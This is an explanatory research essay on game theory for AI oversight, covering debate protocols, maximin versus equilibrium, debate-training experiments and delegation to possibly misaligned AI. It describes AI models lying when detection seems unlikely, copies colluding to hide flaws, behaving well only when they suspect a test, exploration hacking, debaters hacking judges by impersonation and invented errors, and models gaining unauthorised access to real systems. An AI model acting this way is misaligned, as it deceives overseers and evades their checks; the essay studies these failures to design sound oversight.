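The top row is the original example of the honest and the lying debater. In the bottom row, the AI has to be about 99% sure that its lie will be missed before it lies, so a wide margin between c and s protects against most beliefs. Nearly all of this protection comes from c, because if honesty hardly ever loses, the AI has almost nothing to gain by lying. Treating exposed lies more harshly does little to deter an AI that expects its lie to be missed. When c is 1, the threshold is also 1, and no belief makes lying better than honesty.

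Margins measured with human judges are much narrower. The honest side won about 58% of the debates that Carro and colleagues ran. If a lie wins 42% of the time when the opponent finds it and always wins when the opponent misses it, an AI gains from lying once it thinks the opponent has more than about a 28% chance of missing the lie.

Designers can widen a margin by repeating the debate, but how much this helps depends on why the opponent misses lies. In doubly-efficient debate, where c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, holding 101 debates and taking the majority raised the threshold from 1/3 to about 98%. That calculation assumed that Bob was careless in every debate or in none. If he instead misses the lie in each debate independently with probability m, a lie wins each debate with probability 2/5 + 3m/5, which exceeds 3/5 when m is above 1/3. The threshold then falls back to 1/3, because an answer that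 is more likely to win a single debate is also more likely to win the majority. Alice gains at most two percentage points by lying, since honesty already wins 98% of the time, but if Bob misses half the lies, her false answer wins the majority almost every time. Rejecting the answer after a single loss, as in block-sensitivity debate, avoids this problem, provided that an honest Alice never loses.

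Some beliefs about an opponent still lead an AI to play maximin. *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a player who believes that the opponent will hold accurate beliefs and reply rationally, whatever the player does. This player expects to get the worst payoff that each strategy allows, so it plays maximin. An AI debater has such a belief if it thinks its opponent can find any flaw. If it instead thinks it knows a weakness in its opponent, it can profit from that weakness, just as someone cutting a cake can profit from knowing the chooser's tastes.

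### When maximin and equilibrium differ

In a zero-sum game, a player who expects the opponent to play the equilibrium can do no better than maximin. When the players' interests partly overlap, a player's equilibrium and maximin strategies can differ even if they give the same payoff. Aumann and Maschler discussed this kind of game in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle*. In the following example, the row player's payoff comes first.

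| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

If the row player plays top with probability p, its average payoff is 6 − 4p against left and 4p against right. These are equal at p = 3/4, so the maximin strategy is to play top three-quarters of the time, which guarantees an average payoff of 3.

The row player's equilibrium strategy depends on the *column* player's payoffs. Neither player plays a pure strategy in equilibrium, so each must mix in a way that leaves the other indifferent. The column player averages 6p from left and 4 − 2p from right, which are equal at p = 1/2. By the same reasoning, the column player chooses left half the time, and the row player then averages 3 from either row.

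So the equilibrium gives the row player an average payoff of 3, the same amount maximin guarantees, but the equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee it. If the column player uses its own maximin strategy, playing left a quarter of the time, a row player who mixes evenly averages only 2.5.

Ismail (2014) reports in *Maximin equilibrium* that Aumann and Maschler didn't know which strategy to recommend to a rational player, but thought maximin seemed preferable. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) quotes a stronger statement by Aumann from 1985, that it is "hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". Even Harsanyi, who thought maximin was a poor general rule, defended it in these games.

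But two maximin players would each have reason to change strategy. If the column player expects top three-quarters of the time, it should always play left, which gives it 4.5 on average. If the row player expects that, it should play bottom and get 6. A row player with definite beliefs generally uses neither mixture. If it thinks left has probability q, top yields 4 − 2q on average and bottom yields 6q, so it plays top when q is below 1/2 and bottom when q is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2 it is indifferent. Maximin seems reasonable here for a player with little idea of what to expect, but a player with good evidence about the other can do better.

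Ismail gives an example in which players lose a lot by ignoring each other's interests. Each player gets a third option, which gives its user 0 and leaves the other player with −0.01 unless that player uses it too. The new option is the only one that guarantees a payoff of at least 0, so two maximin players both take it. They give up an average of 3 each to avoid losing 0.01. A player who expects the other to look after its own interests has little reason to worry about the new option, because the other player would give up about 3 by using it.

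Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that in some games where interests overlap, two maximin players both do better than they would in any equilibrium. Small changes to the payoffs usually leave this ranking intact.

Experiments with people don't clearly favour either equilibrium or maximin. Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, had 30 students play a game in which a safe option paid 1 and a gamble paid 2 or 0, depending on the other player. In equilibrium, both players gamble half the time and average 1. After 23 rounds, a computer secretly replaced each student's opponent and gambled half the time. In the last 100 rounds, 21 of the students gambled significantly more or less than half the time. This didn't lower their average payoff, because both options average 1 against such an opponent. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*,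 studied two similar games and found that neither equilibrium nor maximin explained more than 53% of choices in either game.

In AI oversight, the players' rewards may not be exactly opposed. For example, both debaters might lose if the judge is confused. In such cases, a proof that honesty is the equilibrium doesn't show that a maximin AI will be honest.

### Opposed goals and different beliefs

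Two AIs with exactly opposed goals can still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. Suppose A thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening and B thinks it has a 40% chance. In an even bet, A wins 1 from B if the event happens and loses 1 to B if it doesn't. A expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and B expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Both want the bet, even though their actual gains always add up to zero.

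The same thing can happen in a debate. Say Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of winning, and Alice could turn the debate to an obscure technical topic. Alice thinks this would raise her chance of winning to 70%, while Bob thinks it would raise his to 60%. Neither has a reason to bring the judge back to the original question, even if the new topic hides a serious flaw in one side's case.

Maximin doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the debaters disagree about the judge, not about each other's strategies. A maximin debater that averages over the judge's possible reactions still uses its own probabilities for them, so it accepts the same bet. A debater that considers a range of probabilities is less likely to accept it. If Bob thinks the judge's chance of siding with Alice could be anywhere from 30% to 55%, he can count on winning only 45% of the time, so he objects. A debater might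 also become suspicious when its opponent welcomes a change of subject.

The comments on *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* raise this problem. Kovařík, who wrote the post, accepts it and gives the example of a piece of chocolate that you think is poison and I don't. If you hate me, we will both be happy for me to eat it. But Kovařík assumes that the debaters are copies of one model, which would remove most such disagreements about facts. Copies are also likely to have learned the same goal. A commenter worries that separately trained debaters might learn different stand-ins for winning. For example, one might want a finger on the reward button and the other a current in the wire behind it. They could then work together to create a strange situation that both count as a win.

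### Debaters that are copies of one model

Copies can also predict each other. Alice can estimate whether Bob will find a flaw by considering whether she would find it in his place. This makes a careless lie riskier, but it helps her if she uses an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can locate the mistake. She can be nearly certain that Bob will miss it, so few margins are wide enough to deter her.

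A harder problem arises if an AI treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability r that its copy will make the same choice it does. It then expects an average of 2r from cooperating and r + 3(1 − r), or 3 − 2r, from defecting. Cooperation is better when r is above 3/4, even though defection is a dominant strategy. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, a player considers only what its choice causes. The copy can't see or respond to the player's choice, so a causal reasoner defects.

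In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of language models could coordinate in this way. They told each of thirteen models that the other player was running the same model, and asked it to maximise its own reward in a single round without communication. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma.

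Several smaller models did badly when the players had to choose *different* actions, scoring below −0.5 because the copies kept making the same choice. The smaller models also coordinated poorly in team games with at least four agents, but Sinishaw and colleagues left the two frontier models out of those games because of the cost.

These results show that copies can do better than equilibrium without communicating, but the reason is unclear because every game was between copies. A model that would cooperate with anyone could score just as well as one that reasoned about its copy. The study also didn't score two-player zero-sum games, which are the closest to debate.

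In a single debate, copies can't both win, so coordination doesn't improve their combined chance of winning. But correlation can still remove their reason to be honest. Take the earlier example of two equally able debaters, in which honesty beats lying with probability h and each side wins half the time if both make the same choice. If the opponent's choice is independent, honesty raises a debater's chance of winning by h − 1/2. That is 8 percentage points when h is 0.58. A debater who reasons evidentially, and thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability r, expects honesty to raise its chance by

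(1 − r)(2h − 1).

At r = 0.9 this is only 1.6 points, and at r = 1 it is zero. Any other aim the copies share could then determine what they do. For example, both might keep quiet about a type of flaw they don't want people to learn about, and each would still win half the time.

Honesty is a dominant strategy in this game, so by the usual argument, beliefs about the opponent don't matter. That argument assumes the opponent's choice stays fixed while the debater compares its options. A causal reasoner makes the same assumption and stays honest. A maximin debater also stays honest, because it guards against a copy that chooses differently.

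### How language models respond to opponents

Language models respond well to an opponent whose strategy they know. Shadarevian and colleagues scored how well each model responded to a programmed opponent in five of their card games, from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

| Model | Program disclosed | Program hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
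| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores slightly above 1 reflect sampling error. The two stronger models exploited the opponent's strategy almost perfectly when it was disclosed, but did less well when they had to infer it from a single deal. Models whose written reasoning discussed the opponent more didn't win noticeably more in the games where the opponent mattered most. A debater in training would have far more evidence than these models had, because it could face the same opponent thousands of times.

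Equilibrium play often requires randomizing between actions, but the strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same position. This doesn't seem to have hurt them much. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that a well-informed opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting it. Of the decisions they could score against the equilibrium, GPT-6 Astra made 99.1% without any loss.

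Weaker models sometimes form good beliefs but don't act on them. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models in repeated matrix games, a version of poker and a game about finding a hidden impostor. They trained simple statistical tools, called linear probes, to read facts such as the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked. Acting optimally on these internal beliefs would have earned the model more in about 95% of games. Pushing the internal activity towards a particular belief had only a weak effect on the model's actions.

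This makes the belief threshold harder to use. Designers who ask an AI how likely its opponent is to miss a lie may get an answer that differs from the AI's internal estimate. Even if they could read that estimate, the AI might not act on it. Failing to act on it might make a weak model more honest than the formula implies, but it would be unwise to count on this with frontier models, which are good at exploiting a disclosed strategy.

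A model that plays the equilibrium may just be following the game's description. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its descriptions of two of its four games stated what the equilibrium was.

### Beliefs about whether a situation is real

An AI may also have beliefs about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

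The evidence that the models' beliefs affected their conduct is mixed. One model stopped its attack immediately after realising that the systems were real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually carried on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make this less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same until the evidence against a simulation became unambiguous. Two newer models, tested in a simulated copy of the incident, took harmful actions only after stating that the situation was simulated.

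Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the evidence came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards justifying its actions.

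The belief threshold relies on the AI estimating the chance of a miss before it decides whether to lie. If the AI instead adjusts the estimate to justify a lie it already favours, even a 99% threshold may offer little protection.

In these incidents, a belief that nothing was real may have made harmful actions seem acceptable. An AI that wanted to avoid getting caught would have the opposite reason to care, and would behave *better* when it suspected a test. Suppose verifiers catch 90% of cheating in tests but only 10% in ordinary use. The risk-neutral AI in the earlier deterrence example refrains from cheating when the chance of detection is above 2/3. If it thinks it is in a test with probability t, it expects detection with probability

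0.9t + 0.1(1 − t) = 0.1 + 0.8t.

It therefore refrains when t is above about 71%. If it can recognise tests reliably, it will behave well in them and cheat in ordinary use, and the designers will learn very little from its test results.

Designers can make tests harder to recognise, or check ordinary work at the same rate. Cut-and-choose checks do the second, because the verifier inspects a random part of the work itself and there is no separate test to recognise.

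## What breaks when the AI runs on trained habits

A debater that lies because it expects its opponent to miss the flaw is still choosing by expected payoff, but a trained network may not be. Training makes rewarded responses more likely, and the network keeps producing them afterwards. An equilibrium theorem applies to a network only if training found the equilibrium strategies and the network still follows them on new questions.

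### Average play and the latest policy

There is a well-known route from learning to maximin, and it goes through regret. Regret compares what a player earned over many rounds with what the best single strategy would have earned against the same opponents. If you play sᵢ in round i and your opponent plays tᵢ, your average regret after T rounds is

maxₛ (1/T) Σᵢ u(s, tᵢ) − (1/T) Σᵢ u(sᵢ, tᵢ).

A no-regret algorithm is a learning rule that brings this towards zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

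Suppose both players of a zero-sum game have an average regret of at most ε. Let U be your average payoff, v the value of the game, and s̄ the average of all the strategies you played. Some strategy earns at least v against your opponent's average play, so your low regret means that U is at least v − ε. Your opponent's low regret means that no strategy of theirs would have held you below U − ε. Together these give

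minₜ u(s̄, t) ≥ U − ε ≥ v − 2ε.

Your average strategy is therefore within 2ε of maximin, even if neither player ever thought about the worst case.

A learner's latest strategy can be much worse than its average strategy. In the heads-or-tails betting game, the maximin strategy is to pick heads 40% of the time. Suppose a learner's probability of heads swings between 10% and 70% and averages 40%. The average strategy guarantees an expected payoff of zero, but at either end of the swing, an opponent who knows the current strategy can expect to win 75 cents a round.

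*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that under an idealised version of a large family of no-regret rules, where learning is continuous, the players' strategies keep returning close to where they started and never settle. The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their pure strategies. It doesn't apply if honesty is always strictly better than lying, because the equilibrium is then pure and a learner has no reason to move away from it.

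Developers could reproduce the average by saving many versions of a model and picking one at random for each question. But they normally release a single version, which the theorem about averages doesn't cover.

Debate also has far more possible moves than a betting game. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, consider games with N possible statements, where N might be 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Average regret after T rounds can still fall in proportion to √(ln N / T), so for this N it takes roughly 70,000 rounds to get below 0.1, ignoring a constant factor. But the algorithm needs a procedure that finds the best of all N statements after adding random noise to the payoffs, while a language model in training only tries statements it already has some tendency to make.

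Even the average can fail to converge if the game changes. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows this for games whose payoffs change in a repeating pattern. Designers change the game of debate whenever they update the judge or the mix of questions, though usually not in a regular cycle.

### Forgetting how to refute lies

Irving and colleagues worried that debate training could fall into a cycle. Both debaters learn to point out flaws as they learn to be honest. Once nobody lies, they get no more practice at refuting lies and lose the skill. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

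A small game shows why this could happen. Suppose Bob's network has limited capacity, so it can specialise in catching lies or in finding weak points in honest answers, but can't do both well. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

| | Bob specialises in lies | Bob specialises in honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 70% | 60% |
| Alice lies | 30% | 90% |

When Alice is honest, Bob does better by specialising in honest answers. Alice then does better by lying, so Bob switches to specialising in lies, which makes Alice honest again. The only equilibrium is mixed, so this is the kind of game where learners can cycle forever.

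Reaching the equilibrium wouldn't fully solve the problem either. At equilibrium, Alice is honest 6/7 of the time and wins about 64% of her debates whatever Bob does. This is also her maximin strategy, since always being honest guarantees her only 60%. So if Bob has to give up one skill to gain another, Alice lies one time in seven even when she plays maximin. The guarantees for debate protocols assume that Bob doesn't face this trade-off.

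Lack of practice could be a problem even without a limit on capacity. If Alice lies in one debate in 10,000 and each training step uses 500 debates, about 95% of steps contain no lies at all. Irving and colleagues suggested training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages, some of which would still lie. They noted that this isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always necessary. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, and later versions became stronger without one.

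### Strong Go programs with cheap weaknesses

Later work on Go showed that strength of this kind can coexist with serious weaknesses. A program that plays itself wins half its games however badly it plays, so a steady win rate in self-play says little about its worst case. The relevant measure is exploitability,

v − minₜ u(s, t),

which is how far below the value of the game the best possible opponent can push strategy s. A maximin strategy has an exploitability of zero. Nobody can compute this number for Go, but any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound.

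Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat it. Its training used less than 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. Its main trick was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

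Go is in some ways an easy setting for worst-case play, because it is exactly zero-sum and its rules determine the winner without error. KataGo still learned a habit that failed badly in positions that rarely came up in its self-play.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to the program's training. For the other two, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and built a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence. A "visit" in the table is one step of the program's search before a move.

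| Defence | Search by the defender | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack (December 2023 version) | 512 visits | 91% |
| Examples of the attack (May 2024 version) | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The two rows for nine rounds show the same attacker, so more search almost stopped it. But another attacker won 42% of games against that defender even at 65,536 visits. The defenders mostly resisted the attacks they had trained on and lost to variants. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring of stones, which people find easy to defend against once they know about it.

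Because the weakness persisted with a different network, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that trains only against itself may settle into a local equilibrium, where small changes to its play don't help but a large change would. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approximate an equilibrium.

*GARIP* (2026) proposes a method of the second kind, which keeps the current policy close to a running average of its past versions. Its main test is to freeze the trained policy and train a new opponent to beat it. The method helped in games where ordinary self-play gets stuck in cycles. In a board game without cycles, ordinary self-play was the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only 25% of the time. So ordinary self-play can be enough, but developers need to train a new opponent against it to find out.

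In debate, the harm depends on which side has the weakness. If a strange critique can defeat an honest Alice, the designers lose some correct answers, but if a strange lie can defeat Bob, training may teach Alice to tell it. Bob has an advantage over the frozen KataGo because he keeps learning while Alice searches for lies that work, though he can learn only from the lies she tries.

### The four claims of the debate safety case

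Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, rests on four claims.

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
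2. In any such equilibrium, the AI makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the AI is in use, because training continues.
4. An AI with this error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in the setting where it works.

The equilibrium in the first claim is between whole policies, not between strategies for a single debate. The developer needs a proof that two models of realistic size can reach such an equilibrium, and must show that training has levelled off and hasn't stopped at a local equilibrium, as it may have in Go. Buhl and colleagues have little evidence for this last requirement. Computers can quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that.

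They guess that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. Bob might never use a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. The developer would therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up strategies that would earn much more reward. Such a guarantee would largely replace an assumption about how the AI chooses, because if no other policy would earn much more, it matters less whether calculation or habit produced the current one.

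Nobody knows how to get a guarantee like this. One proposed test, similar to the attacks on Go programs, is to freeze Alice, keep training Bob, and see whether Alice's reward falls. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debate training was slow to remove deliberately introduced underperformance, and slower still with weaker judges or longer debates.

The third claim deals with changes after training. The AI's answers and actions continue to go through debate, and the developer updates the model at regular intervals. Let ρ be the most harm one decision can do, k the number of decisions between updates, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss compared with an aligned AI is then, up to constant factors, at most

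ρk√T + ρε′T.

The loss per decision from learning (the first term) shrinks over time, but the loss per decision from mistakes that debate doesn't catch (the second term) does not. With k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, and the second is larger from then on.

The fourth claim has to hold even if those mistakes are the worst ones possible. If an AI takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are bad, the developer has to show that even the most damaging combination of ten bad actions would not be enough for successful sabotage. Buhl and colleagues would run the AI in an offline data centre and reset it after each project so that bad actions can't accumulate. The argument fails when one or two mistakes could be catastrophic, because the harm would happen before the next update.

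### Google DeepMind's debate training

The experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026 gives some evidence on the first two claims. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the debates and didn't change during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. Alice began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and Alice and Bob split the reward in proportion to their votes.

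The problems were competition mathematics with known answers, but debate training didn't use those answers. Kenton and colleagues used them to measure accuracy and to train a third model for comparison.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised accuracy from 72.6% with the judge alone to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached with true answers. This gain is small and comes from only three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened after the peak. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, even as reward kept rising, so a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop.

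Without a critic, Alice developed habits that show what the judge was rewarding. She began to insert comments posing as the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the debaters against each other and found no clear cycles, which is better evidence than a steady win rate. But every opponent came from the same training run. A Go program with the ring weakness could pass the same check, because its earlier and later versions wouldn't have learned the attack either. A stronger test would be to train a new critic against the final Alice.

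In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training corrected dishonesty only where it lost debates. When Alice was told to give wrong answers, she sometimes gave this away at first by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. Training overrode the instruction, probably because solving the problems was an easier way to win. But when Bob was told to mislead a weakened judge, he invented errors throughout training because the judge kept believing him.

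Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in the early runs, when Bob could win by writing at length. Even with a word limit, he used bold text and capitals to insist that her solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers mostly don't mind this, because after training they discard Bob and keep only Alice's first answer. But they worry that the limit may also stop him from explaining subtle mistakes.

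Refuting a mistake also depends on the judge. Bob learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him directly for it, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. The experiment didn't really test the worry about forgetting, because Bob probably had plenty of mistakes to practise on. Even at her best, Alice was wrong on about a quarter of the held-out problems.

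### A critic that learned to win unfairly

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, with a less reassuring result. Alice's accuracy rose, and with the weaker of two judges it ended between the accuracy of a model trained without a critic and that of one trained on true answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the weaker judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps, mainly because it increasingly rejected correct solutions.

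Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer debates, he first agreed with Alice, then attacked her solution in his last turn, when she could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B |
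| Problems | Hard enough to leave room for improvement | Mostly within the model's ability at the start |
| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Judge's reliability | Roughly stable | Fell |

The length of critiques may plausibly explain the different results, given what Bob did in Kenton and colleagues' early runs. Speaking last can't fully explain them, because Bob also spoke last in their main experiment. They suggest that the difference came from the problems instead. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems, so the researchers cut its reasoning short to leave room for improvement. A critic with few real mistakes to find may learn to invent them, which would be a version of Irving and colleagues' worry. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and Wells and colleagues showed results from a single random seed.

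Alice improved even though the judge got worse. This is possible because training responds to the difference in how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones. Alice usually loses, but being correct raises her chance of winning by 15 percentage points. Training can therefore favour honest answers even when honesty guarantees very little. If Bob's attacks reduced both rates to 5%, this incentive would disappear.

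Other experiments cast doubt on whether debate's benefits come from approaching an equilibrium. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) selected the best of many sampled answers instead of training the models. Improving Alice against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. But Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than runs with no critic. If a fixed critic is enough on some tasks, debate can help there without either side approaching maximin.

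In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60% and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. They conclude that training may not be able to find an equilibrium that exists in theory. That is true in general, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They mainly used a model with one billion parameters, its sub-claims were often incoherent, and Alice's policy barely changed during training. It seems more likely that training made little progress than that it converged on the wrong policy.

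### Questions outside the training distribution

An error rate measured in training applies only to the training mix of questions. If no type of question becomes more than w times as common in use, an unchanged policy's error rate is at most w times as high, by the same arithmetic as the quantilizer's cost bound. For example, an AI with a 1% error rate in training could be wrong up to 20% of the time if some type of question became 20 times as common. The training error rate sets no limit on the error rate in use if the AI is asked a type of question that training never included.

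A habit of fooling the judge may carry over to new problems more easily than a habit of answering correctly. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of their problems, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. Models that learned to convince the judge showed a smaller gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many kinds of questions, so a trick that works on one works on many, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore change a model's behaviour on many others.

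The evidence so far comes mostly from mathematics, where a skilled critic can often point to a definite error. On questions of judgment or taste, the judge will find it harder to tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one. Irving and colleagues said from the start that they didn't design debate to handle unfamiliar situations.

Habits can also help. Once the developers discard Bob, Alice has no opponent to expose a lie and no debate to win, so an AI that chose only by its chance of winning would no longer have a reason to be honest. If Alice is still honest, it is because training made honesty a habit or gave her some other reason for it. Buhl and colleagues think a proven limit on the error rate should make us more confident that an AI means well in general, but their safety case doesn't rely on this. It keeps the debates and the training going while the AI is in use.

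## Letting the overseer play maximin instead

Designers who can't predict how an AI will choose can apply worst-case reasoning to their own choice. Let r be a rule that the overseer could impose, a anything the AI might do under that rule, and V the overseer's payoff. The overseer picks the rule that achieves

maxᵣ minₐ V(r, a).

This formula represents the AI only as a list of actions it might take, so the overseer does not predict which one the AI will choose.

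Suppose the best rule guarantees the overseer a payoff of at least 10, whichever listed action the AI takes. If a risk-seeking AI gambles, the overseer's average payoff is still at least 10, because every possible payoff is. An AI that acts on its beliefs about others, or on habits left by training, still takes one of the listed actions. The guarantee therefore holds under all three departures from maximin. The cake chooser's half, the quantilizer's cost bound and random checks on a single prover all give the human side a guarantee of this kind.

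An overseer can also plan for the worst case about one thing and still rely on a prediction about the AI. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across different probabilities for the states of the world. But the rule must be incentive-compatible, meaning that the agent does best by reporting the state truthfully. The result therefore still assumes that the agent picks the report it prefers.

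An overseer that plays maximin guarantees a minimum outcome but loses some of the benefit of a well-disposed AI, because limits that stop a hostile AI from doing harm usually also stop a helpful one from doing good.

### Fudenberg and Liang's delegation model

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out this trade-off for a designer who lets an AI decide which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients the treatment helps, but not which patients it helps. The AI knows how the patients' other data relate to the treatment's success. An aligned AI tries to maximise the designer's payoff, and a misaligned one tries to minimise it.

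The designer controls what fraction of each group the AI treats and how much the AI's data can reveal. The designer chooses data for which a patient's chance of benefiting, given what the AI sees, always lies between a lower and an upper limit.

Each design then has two scores. The best-case score assumes the AI is aligned and the data are as useful as the limits allow. The worst-case score assumes the AI is misaligned and the data are as easy to misuse as the limits allow. A design is on the risk-reward frontier if no other design improves one score without lowering the other.

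Suppose there are 900 patients, and the treatment would help 400 and harm 500. Without the AI, the designer should treat nobody and score 0. If the designer places no limits on the data and has the AI treat 400 patients, an aligned AI picks the 400 whom the treatment helps and scores +400, while a misaligned AI picks 400 whom it harms and scores −400. (Without a fixed treatment rate, the misaligned AI could treat all 500 whom the treatment harms and score −500.) Treating fewer patients reduces the gain and the loss equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, without limits on the data, each extra point in the best case lowers the worst case by a point.

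Limits on what the data can show can improve this exchange. Suppose the data can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below 1/3. The designer has the AI treat 150 patients. In the best case, all 150 are certain to benefit, so the score is +150. The other 750 patients include the remaining 250 whom the treatment would help, exactly the 1/3 that the limit requires. In the worst case, the AI picks patients with only a 1/3 chance of benefiting, so the treatment helps 50 and harms 100, for a score of −50. The designer now gains three points in the best case for every point lost in the worst case.

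### Why the information limits are asymmetric

In this group the treatment harms more patients than it helps, so the AI is useful only if it can find the patients who would benefit. An aligned AI therefore needs strong evidence of benefit, while a misaligned AI needs strong evidence of harm, because it has to treat a fixed number of people and will pick the worst candidates it can identify. The designer should let the AI see conclusive evidence of benefit but restrict evidence of harm. The restriction also hinders an aligned AI, which can no longer distinguish 250 of the patients it could have helped from the 500 whom the treatment would harm.

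If the treatment usually helps a group, the designer would treat everyone in it by default, and the AI's job is to find the patients who should not be treated. The designer should then allow conclusive evidence of harm and restrict evidence of benefit.

How strict the limit should be depends on how much the designer cares about the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang score designs with the Hurwicz criterion, giving weight η to the worst case and 1 − η to the best. Let p be the share of patients whom the treatment helps, with p below 1/2, and let τ be the lower limit on a patient's chance of benefiting. With no upper limit, the best fraction to treat is (p − τ)/(1 − τ). The best-case score per patient equals this fraction, and the worst-case score is 2τ − 1 times it. The weighted score is then

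(p − τ)/(1 − τ) − 2η(p − τ),

which is highest at

τ = 1 − √((1 − p)/(2η)).

In the example, p = 4/9 and η = 5/8, so the formula gives a limit of 1/3. If the formula gives a negative number, the designer sets no limit, and if it gives p or more, the designer shuts the AI out.

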